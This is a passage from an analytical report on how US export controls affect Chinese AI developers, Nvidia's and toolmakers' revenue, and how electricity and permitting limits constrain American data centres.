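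DeepSeek managed demand through prices. When it launched V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It soon cut the Pro price permanently by 75 per cent. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* says DeepSeek did not disclose whether a larger supply of Huawei chips had made the cut possible. If a larger supply did make it possible, the shortage was partly temporary.

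Delays to new models would be more direct evidence of slower development. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, that month. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites one source's view that the new American rule on rented compute could push the release to early 2027 or later. Moonshot rents much of its training compute abroad. If it lost all of that rented compute, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027.

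KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, notes that all of these dates come from insiders. It also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Under the formula, with g at 12, a six-month delay corresponds to Moonshot's compute falling by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, a loss of roughly 70 per cent. That is plausible for a company that trains mainly on rented chips.

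The rule took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for existing rentals, so it can hardly have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its November date. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' stronger protection against distillation. Moonshot's delay is a forecast that depends on losing all foreign compute, but the company is already looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

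Z.ai and Moonshot could provide a useful comparison in 2027. Both face stronger protection against distillation, but Z.ai should depend less on foreign chip rentals because it has started running its own data centre on Chinese chips. If Moonshot's releases slipped much further than Z.ai's, the loss of rented chips would be a more likely cause than the protection against distillation.

### Sparse models and efficiency research

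Chinese developers have compensated for scarce chips partly by building models that need less computation. Most of their leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into sections and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. Using all 1.6 trillion would take about 33 times as many operations per token, though the model would probably also be more capable.

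Longer texts also require more computation per token, because a step called attention compares each new token with the text before it. DeepSeek's V4 models first compress the stored record of earlier tokens. Some layers then use only the most relevant entries, while others compress the record more heavily and use all of it. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for stored text. The savings are largest when a model handles long documents or long tasks, and smaller when it trains on shorter texts.

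Chan describes a third method, quantization, which stores a model's parameters as shorter numbers. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits per number, although some research has found that very low precision makes models worse. The combined savings matter to customers. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, said in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese models handled reasonably well about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models.

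American companies can use the same methods, particularly when Chinese developers publish them. A shared improvement leaves R unchanged but raises g, so it shortens the lag without giving the follower a larger share of compute. If g doubled from 12 to 24, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 8.7 months instead of 11.1. To overtake American companies, Chinese companies would need to find improvements faster and keep them private for a time.

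That is difficult with few chips. Epoch reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can copy published ideas. More researchers would be of limited help. In a forecast by the AI Futures Project, AI enlarges the pool of top researchers a thousandfold, but progress speeds up only 25 times because the researchers have too little compute to test their ideas. The forecast's assumptions are contested, but Lin describes the same problem on a smaller scale, with chips tied up in serving users.

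Some discoveries also favour whoever has more compute. Epoch describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs were tiny by current standards, so not every new method will necessarily behave this way at the frontier. If one does, a wider compute gap makes it worth more to American companies.

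### Distillation

Distillation gives a follower a more one-sided advantage, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics exam. Smaller models trained on its answers scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Epoch thinks distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. With g at 12, a threefold saving would offset about five months of the lag.

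American companies and agencies say Chinese developers have extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. The same month, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" since 2024 through bulk subscriptions. The agencies also said this extraction had let DeepSeek understate its training costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific self-reliance.

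The amounts alleged are large enough to matter. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Moonshot would have passed that figure if its exchanges with Claude averaged only 175 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. The accusers have commercial or political interests in the dispute, but Reuters' source, who was familiar with Moonshot's work, said that stronger safeguards had slowed that work. Moonshot has since begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to Reuters. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to the report.

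Chan, who regards the campaigns as serious, told the committee that distillation could not fully explain China's progress and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Distillation also has a technical limit, according to Epoch, because models learn to reason across many kinds of task mainly through large amounts of trial and error, and a developer has to supply the compute for that itself.

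Distillation can keep Chinese models close to the models American companies sell to the public, but it helps little with models those companies don't release. If the lag grows in 2027, tighter limits on access to American models may be as much a cause as tighter limits on chips, since both changed in the same few months.

### If the compute gap widens

The gap may well grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, and American companies are building larger ones. Each doubling of R adds about 3.3 months to the lag if g is 12, and 2.1 months if g is 50. Sparse designs would still make Chinese models cheap to run, but American companies could combine the same designs with more chips. Distillation would become more valuable to Chinese developers and easier for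 American companies to restrict. If a lead in compute compounds through AI research, as Anthropic argues, the lag could lengthen even if R stayed the same.

### Slower training, higher costs and limited service

The best-supported claim is that chip scarcity limits how many people Chinese companies can serve. Three leading developers have rationed access or charged more, citing a lack of capacity. The controls are a major cause, though not the only one, since a richer company could have bought more chips at the higher price.

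There is also good evidence that the controls make each unit of compute more expensive for Chinese developers. They use a mixture of smuggled, rented and less efficient domestic chips, all of which add costs that an American buyer avoids. The size of the increase is much less certain, and it may not be visible in a model's total cost, because a developer with an efficient design can pay more for each operation and still spend little overall.

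The controls have probably slowed the training of frontier models as well, though nobody has directly measured by how much. A steady lag is consistent with this, because in the formula, controls that keep China's compute at a constant fraction of America's produce a constant lag. With the shares from the worked example, the controls account for just under two months of the seven-month average lag if they affected only prices, and a little over four if they also caused half of the spending gap. Two to four months is a reasonable estimate for the period since 2023, although it depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure and on how much Chinese companies would otherwise have spent.

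## What the controls do to chip makers' sales and research

When the controls keep an advanced chip out of China, its maker either loses the sale or sells the chip to someone else. Jensen Huang and other supporters of sales to China argue that lost sales will eventually reduce American research. Nvidia's accounts do not show this so far, because demand elsewhere has grown much faster than Chinese sales have shrunk. Companies that sell chipmaking equipment depend more on China and have more to lose.

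### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's annual reports show that its Chinese revenue more than doubled between the last year before the controls and the year to January 2025, while China's share of its total revenue halved.

| Year to late January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion |
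| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% | $7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion |

The figures count Hong Kong as part of China and cover all products, including graphics cards for gamers. They are based on the customer's billing address, so they exclude chips that a Singapore company buys and rents to Chinese customers. A worldwide slump in gaming sales contributed to the dip in the year to January 2023, when the first chip controls were in force for only the last few months.

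If China had kept its 26 per cent share of Nvidia's sales, it would have bought about $40 billion of the company's products in the year to January 2025, instead of $17 billion. The $23 billion difference is probably an overestimate of the sales Nvidia lost to the controls. American cloud companies were increasing their orders unusually fast, so China's share would have fallen anyway, and Nvidia could not have made enough chips for everyone.

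### Chips designed for a limit that moves

Nvidia lost money most visibly on the H20, a chip it designed to fit just under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, about 10 per cent of its revenue for the quarter, for unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy. Jin and colleagues cite this charge as evidence of how much the controls disrupted the market.

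Nvidia's H20 inventory lost most of its value because few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a buyer outside China, though.

The US government reversed its decision in July 2025 and the next month asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales, but sales to China did not recover. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China (Motley Fool call transcript, 2025). By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, so the American reversal could no longer restore sales.

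Nvidia had a similar experience with the A800 and H800, which it designed for the 2022 limits and had to stop selling to China a year later. A chip maker orders wafers and memory months in advance, so a sudden rule change can leave it with half-finished products that have no buyer. More notice would reduce the waste, but it would also let Chinese buyers stock up, as they did with Samsung's memory in December 2024. Some waste is therefore hard to avoid if a control is to be effective. This is a weak justification for the H20 losses, because the government dropped the restriction within three months.

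### The H200 licences and why sales stopped

The H200 carries less of this risk, since it is a standard product that Nvidia can sell anywhere. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where the tariff is charged, before they go to China.

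In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. The tariff on those sales would be about $600 million if the declared value matched the sale price. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so the licensed sales made up 2.1 per cent. Total revenue grew by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, about eight times the value of the licensed sales to China.

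On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. The forecast was for $130 billion in the following quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That margin of $3.9 billion is larger than all the licensed sales. Kress's statement about shipments is stronger evidence that sales had ended than the forecast is, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no Chinese data-centre chip revenue and then sold $2.4 billion.

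Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import limits are the best-documented cause. The limits were already blocking deliveries in early November, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters.

Reuters' report of 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or Reuters' two sources overstated their number.

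Nvidia may also have had its own reasons. Huang, who had lobbied for the licences, resigned on 12 November. On the day of the announcement, the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The new American rule on rented compute had appeared the day before, but it was aimed at data centres outside China and did not withdraw the H200 licences.

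Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). By early December he was again defending sales to China, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia could decide to resume shipments, but large ones would still need Beijing's approval.

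### What a lost sale costs when chips are scarce

The damage from a lost Chinese sale depends on what Nvidia does with the chip instead:

loss = profit on the Chinese order − profit on the order that replaces it.

Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in revenue after the cost of making its products. It loses nothing by missing a Chinese order if another customer pays the same price. If Nvidia has to absorb the 25 per cent tariff, it keeps only about $50 of a $100 Chinese order and earns more by selling to the other customer.

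Chips have been in short supply, and in November 2025 Nvidia announced that its "cloud GPUs are sold out". Its quarterly revenue has since doubled. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's revenue against the China restrictions.

However, other sales probably would not fully replace lost H200 sales to China. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, use a newer TSMC process, so cancelling an H200 frees memory and packaging capacity but not the production line that Rubin needs. The January 2026 rule also requires exporters to certify that Chinese sales do not take factory capacity from American customers. If those certifications are accurate, FDD Action is wrong to assume that Chinese orders mostly displace others, at least when the other customers are American. Losing the licensed sales would therefore cost Nvidia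 between nothing and their full gross profit, which at its average margin is about $1.8 billion a quarter before the tariff.

The loss of Chinese customers would become expensive for Nvidia if demand fell. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The products it sold in that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate. They make sense if sales keep growing quickly. If sales stalled, Nvidia would have parts on order without buyers for the finished chips.

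### Chinese demand in other countries

Nvidia has more at stake in chips that Chinese companies rent abroad than in chips it sells them directly. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. At the latest quarterly rate, that is 10 to 14 per cent of the total.

Nvidia had begun to reduce this business before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean report that Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly refusing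 to deliver servers that buyers in the region had already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues use public trade statistics to value the affected trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

These operators now bear some of the cost of changing export limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. They bought chips for a use that was legal at the time and may have to find other tenants within months. Their chips are at least standard models that other customers want.

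The quarter to January 2027 will test whether scarcity protects Nvidia's sales. The company made its $130 billion forecast a day after the new rule appeared. If it reaches that figure without the Southeast Asian orders, other buyers will have made up for them. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because demand could weaken for reasons unrelated to China.

### Equipment and memory makers

Toolmakers rely on China far more than Nvidia does. Applied Materials earned 37 per cent of its revenue there in its 2024 financial year, and Lam Research earned 42 per cent. Tokyo Electron's share is higher still, at 45 per cent.

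The controls at first coincided with a boom in sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, when China accounted for 36 per cent of the Dutch company's total. Chinese factories could not buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but they bought large numbers of older ones, partly because they feared further restrictions. These early purchases reduce later ones, and in October 2025 ASML warned that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026.

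The greater danger for toolmakers is that their Chinese customers will not return. CSIS found that Chinese rivals have already taken a growing share of the Chinese market. A Chinese factory that has spent a year adapting its production to a local etching machine has little reason to switch back. Nvidia's Chinese customers can also change suppliers, but Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace what Nvidia would sell them.

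American toolmakers can also lose sales to foreign competitors when allied governments do not match American rules. If Lam cannot sell a machine to a Chinese factory but its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron can, Tokyo Electron gains the revenue and China still gets the machine. A shared rule prevents this shift in sales between allies but increases the total sales their companies lose.

Memory makers can redirect sales more easily. High-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide, so Samsung and SK Hynix can sell Nvidia and other chip designers the memory that they may not sell to China. Their factories in China are more vulnerable to the controls, because they need American equipment to run and upgrade. In August 2025 the US government withdrew the standing permission that had let both companies import this equipment freely, then at the end of the year replaced it with approval for 2026 only.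 A factory takes years to pay for itself, so one-year permission makes further investment risky. A Chinese restriction hurt Micron, the American memory maker, in 2023, when Beijing barred its products from critical infrastructure.

### Whether lost revenue reduces research

The broadest evidence of harm to American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), in which the economists Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva compared suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other firms. The affected suppliers' shares fell relative to the market, a total loss of $130 billion in value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, and the economists found no sign that they replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

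These results suggest that the average supplier struggles to redirect its sales, unlike Nvidia during a chip shortage. But a fall in share prices reflects what investors expect in the days after an announcement, and investors may be wrong. The study also covers suppliers in many industries, and lower profits do not necessarily mean less research.

A 2024 CSIS study looked at innovation more directly and found no harm to it among thirty firms. This is reassuring about the first two years, but a new chip takes several years to develop, so the study was too early to show the full effect of projects that companies cancelled or never began. Thirty firms are also too few to detect a small effect reliably.

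*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives a gloomier forecast. It estimates that losing the entire Chinese market would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and reduce their research spending by $14 billion, or about a quarter. The fall in research spending is 18 per cent of the lost sales, close to the share of revenue that the industry usually spends on research, so the foundation appears to assume that research falls in proportion to sales, which is disputed. The forecast is also for a complete break with China, and the current controls are much narrower.

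A chip maker's research spending can be only loosely tied to its Chinese sales. Nvidia's research budget grew from $5.3 billion to $12.9 billion in the three years to January 2025, while China's share of its revenue halved. In the latest quarter its operating expenses, mostly research, were $9.2 billion, 57 per cent higher than a year earlier. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, and could replace the entire gross profit from its licensed Chinese sales by cutting those payments by about 6 per cent.

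The controls therefore cannot plausibly reduce Nvidia's research today by leaving it short of cash. They could still weaken its incentive to do research, because a company invests according to what it expects to sell. Huang has valued the Chinese AI chip market at about $50 billion a year, equal to 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters. Permanently losing a market of that size would make some projects less worthwhile. So far, growth elsewhere has easily outweighed that effect.

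The argument that lost sales would reduce research is stronger for toolmakers. A company that earns 40 per cent of its revenue in China and loses half of that has to replace a fifth of its sales, and older machines are not so scarce that other buyers are certain to take them. ASML increased its research spending each year from 2022 to 2024, but its Chinese sales were also rising, so those years do not show how it would respond to a lasting fall.

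## Whether electricity and permits limit American developers

Keeping chips out of China adds to the American lead only if American developers have the electricity to run the chips they buy. Some data centres now wait years for a grid connection, and in November 2026 voters backed restrictions on new data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them. There is good evidence that these limits have raised developers' costs and changed where they build, but much less evidence that they have delayed American models.

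### How a data centre gets electricity

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection, stating how much power the site will need and when. The largest AI data centres need about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Engineers then model the grid with the new site attached to check whether any line would overload and whether the grid would stay stable if the site suddenly switched off. If the grid is too weak, the utility has to build a substation or new lines. The grid operator must give final approval before the site can switch on.

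The queue for these studies is long partly because a developer can apply in several places and then build in only one. In August 2026 Texas had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of them were for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

Texas used to study large requests to connect to the grid one at a time. Each new project changed the assumptions behind studies already under way, so engineers had to repeat those studies, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, now studies a large group of projects together. Developers had to apply for the first group by 24 July 2026 and should get results by 9 April 2027, eight and a half months later,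 according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Developers cause some of the delay themselves, since only about 18 per cent of the first 290 technical models they submitted were acceptable on first review.

Equipment and construction usually take longer than the grid connection study. A large transformer can take two to three years to arrive, and a new long-distance transmission line can take ten years to build. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that its largest new customers might wait up to seven years to be connected.

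Many developers generate their own power with gas turbines beside the data centre. Makers of the largest turbines have several years of orders to fill, so developers also buy smaller, less efficient ones that arrive sooner. Turbines generally need an air-pollution permit, which can take a year, and the data centre usually needs zoning approval from a city or county. xAI ran turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The company argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit, but local groups disputed this.

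### Federal measures to speed up connections

In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centres sited beside power plants. PJM serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its new rules must include a "non-firm" service, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. Customers with non-firm service agree to draw less power when the grid is under strain. Since planners size the grid for the few hours of highest demand, these customers can often connect before the utility builds new lines. In January 2026 FERC also accepted the Southwest Power Pool's new study process for large electricity users. The pool runs the grid across much of the central United States.

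On 18 June FERC gave all six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to defend or change their rules for large users. It asked them to speed up studies, stop data centres from shifting costs to other customers, and accommodate sites that are flexible or have their own generators. An ordinary federal rule would probably have taken two to five years, according to the American Action Forum's *FERC data center orders accelerate grid connection*.

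The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Operators could also ask for a pause of up to 90 days, according to another firm, McGuireWoods. The orders do not cover Texas, whose grid is largely separate from those of other states, or much of the Southeast, including Tennessee. FERC also cannot overrule a county that refuses to approve a building.

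### State and local limits

Texas, long one of the easiest places to build, imposed the most disruptive pause. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before letting any proceed. ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, though smaller sites can still connect. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects that would need about 200 gigawatts, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

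Through the end of 2026, the pause affects 17 sites that had completed every other step. Together they would need 6,608 megawatts within five years. After allowing for cooling, that could run more than six million H100e if the chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a newer and larger Tennessee site. This is more than twice the compute Chinese developers can access. But some of the 17 sites may be cryptocurrency mines, and most of the demand would come later, so a pause of several months delays only part of this compute. ERCOT's audit report is due on 10 December, a week before regulators meet to discuss it.

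New York was the first state to impose a statewide data centre moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). In July Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for data centres over 50 megawatts for up to a year while the state studies their effects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the state had nearly 12 gigawatts of requests waiting in May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the pause covers only certain environmental approvals and is therefore not a ban on construction. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that set the threshold at 20 megawatts. Maine's legislature also approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

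Cities and counties have been more willing than states to stop data centre construction. By August, at least one local government in most states had moved to pause it, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted to pause new applications, the trade publication DCD reports.

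### Who pays for grid upgrades

A utility usually recovers the cost of new lines and substations through its customers' bills. If a data centre pays only part of the cost, or the developer abandons the project after the utility has built the lines, households pay the rest. Gioino (2026) reports in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* that Cornell researchers found data-centre operators pay about 38 per cent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth.

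States are trying to shift more of the cost to developers. In June Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centres pay for their own grid infrastructure. New York is considering a fund that developers would have to pay into. Elsewhere, utilities negotiate terms with each developer and often ask for a financial guarantee. The guarantee can equal ten years of the site's expected energy costs, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Such talks can cause disputes. Utility Dive, an industry news site, reports that another developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, has accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data centre.

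Leading AI developers can afford these charges much more easily than long delays. Huawei's Horinger data centre cost about $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or $38 billion per gigawatt. If a one-gigawatt American site cost the same per gigawatt, a $1 billion charge for grid upgrades would add less than 3 per cent. If its equipment lost its value evenly over five years, each month without power would waste about $630 million. Two idle months would cost more than the grid upgrades, which helps explain why developers pay for expensive on-site turbines.

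That calculation assumes that the chips have already arrived, but a developer that learns of a delay early can postpone its order or send the chips to another site. Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BloombergNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. Even the upper figure is only about $300 million per gigawatt.

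### The November 2026 midterms

Data centres were a major issue in the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in 40. A Gallup poll in March had found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear plant.

The new Congress is more likely to make data centres pay higher grid costs than to stop their construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting new AI data centres. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, that it is unclear how much support a new version of the proposal would attract. President Trump could also veto a bill that passed.

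Cost rules have wider support. The House had already passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider making data centres absorb their electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked a similar bill in September because they thought it too weak, and many preferred the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centres of 150 megawatts or more pay the grid costs they cause. Another bipartisan bill, the GRID Act, would bar new sites of 20 megawatts or more from the grid. Developers would then have to generate all their own power, so they would depend even more on how soon turbine makers could fill their orders.

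The local votes may have a faster effect. Gioino notes that developers may move blocked projects to more welcoming places, which would limit the effect on national computing capacity. Moving still takes time, because the developer has to find land and join another queue. As more places refuse projects, developers will have fewer good sites.

### Chinese and American electricity

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with about 4,400 in the United States. Over the previous ten years, China's yearly output grew by about 4,300 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as the United States generates in a year. American output grew by about 300 in the same period, though growth has since picked up. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, calls energy the input to AI in which the United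 States is "least competitive".

OpenAI made the same point to the White House in October 2025, noting that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than they would at full capacity, so growth in actual output is a better comparison.

AI still uses little of China's electricity. The country has AI chips equivalent to roughly 1.8 million H100s. If they all drew as much power per H100-equivalent as Horinger's, they would use about 33 terawatt-hours a year, or a third of 1 per cent of the country's electricity output. China could power many times more AI chips than it has.

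### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which uses satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100e running on 170 megawatts. These figures and the ones below cover only the computing equipment, not the cooling. Horinger's 81,000 H100e are 7 per cent of the total at Colossus 2, which implies about 1.16 million there. Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts. The power needed for each H100e is therefore

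Horinger: 170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW

Colossus 2: 946,000 kW ÷ 1,160,000 ≈ 0.8 kW.

Huawei's chips need about 2.6 times as much electricity as those in Colossus 2 for the same peak computing performance. Matching that American site with Huawei chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts, 1.5 more than the site uses. On average, China's electricity supply grew fast enough over the decade to 2024 to add those 1.5 gigawatts in about 11 days. Finding the chips would be much harder, because Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

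Plentiful power therefore partly makes up for inefficient chips, but low electricity prices help much less. If Horinger paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and an American site paid 8, Horinger would still spend more on electricity for each H100e, about $920 a year compared with $575. Both figures are small next to the cost of building Horinger, which comes to nearly $16,000 a year for each H100e when spread over five years.

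Horinger's power use per unit of compute is likely to rise because Huawei's latest chip does less arithmetic than its predecessor. Epoch AI projects that the next new building will add about 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. Huawei opened the site's first building in June 2025, 20 months after it began clearing land in October 2023, whereas xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 122 days by using an existing factory.

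### Whether power has delayed American models

American companies have said that power limits how fast they can grow. In July 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called it the biggest constraint, ahead of chips. A few months later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the *BG2* podcast that Microsoft might have chips it could not plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Both companies want faster permits, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the problem. But Nadella also had a reason not to tell investors that expensive chips might sit idle, so his statement is fairly strong evidence of a real shortage.

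Neither statement linked the shortage to a delay in any model. A cloud company that runs short of power can prioritize its best AI customers and turn others away. A frontier developer can also spread inference over several sites, though a large training run is harder to split. Delays to the largest sites should therefore affect new models more than delays to ordinary sites.

Power shortages do not appear to have stopped American companies from adding computing capacity rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Nvidia's revenue has also roughly doubled in a year. Both figures count chips that companies own or buy, whether or not they are running, so some may be waiting for power. But companies would probably not keep increasing their orders if they could not power large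 numbers of chips.

A longer delay could cancel much of the advantage that the controls protect. If American compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month delay at every site would leave developers with half the compute they would otherwise have. By the earlier formula, that would shorten China's lag by about three months, which is probably about as much as the controls have added.

There is no sign of a delay on that scale. The Texas pause exempts sites already running, and New York had few large AI data centres to begin with. Power shortages have probably reduced the American lead by much less than three months so far. They could matter more in 2027, when sites that could not connect in 2026 would have begun operating.

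### Building abroad

A company that can get chips but not power has a reason to build abroad, because chips are easy to ship and new transmission lines can take years to build. A foreign government that can supply a gigawatt in 18 months may therefore win a project from an American state that needs five years, even if the foreign electricity costs more. Gulf states have plentiful energy and approve projects quickly, which gives them bargaining power in their data-centre agreements with Washington.

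An American company that builds data centres abroad because electricity is short at home may need an export licence to ship the chips, and the American government then has to rely on the host country to prevent their diversion. Foreign power supplies also carry risks. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

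Most of the world's AI compute is still in the United States, so foreign sites have mostly added to domestic construction instead of replacing it. That could change if the local restrictions of 2026 spread to where developers are now planning their largest sites.

### Why power may matter more after 2030

For now, China has electricity but too few chips. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects this to change after 2030, when China may be able to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines and the United States may face worse power shortages. The contributor gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute and AI capabilities.

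Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. Using that much power constantly would take about 440 terawatt-hours a year, a tenth of what the United States generated in 2024. China's electricity generation grows by about that much in an average year.

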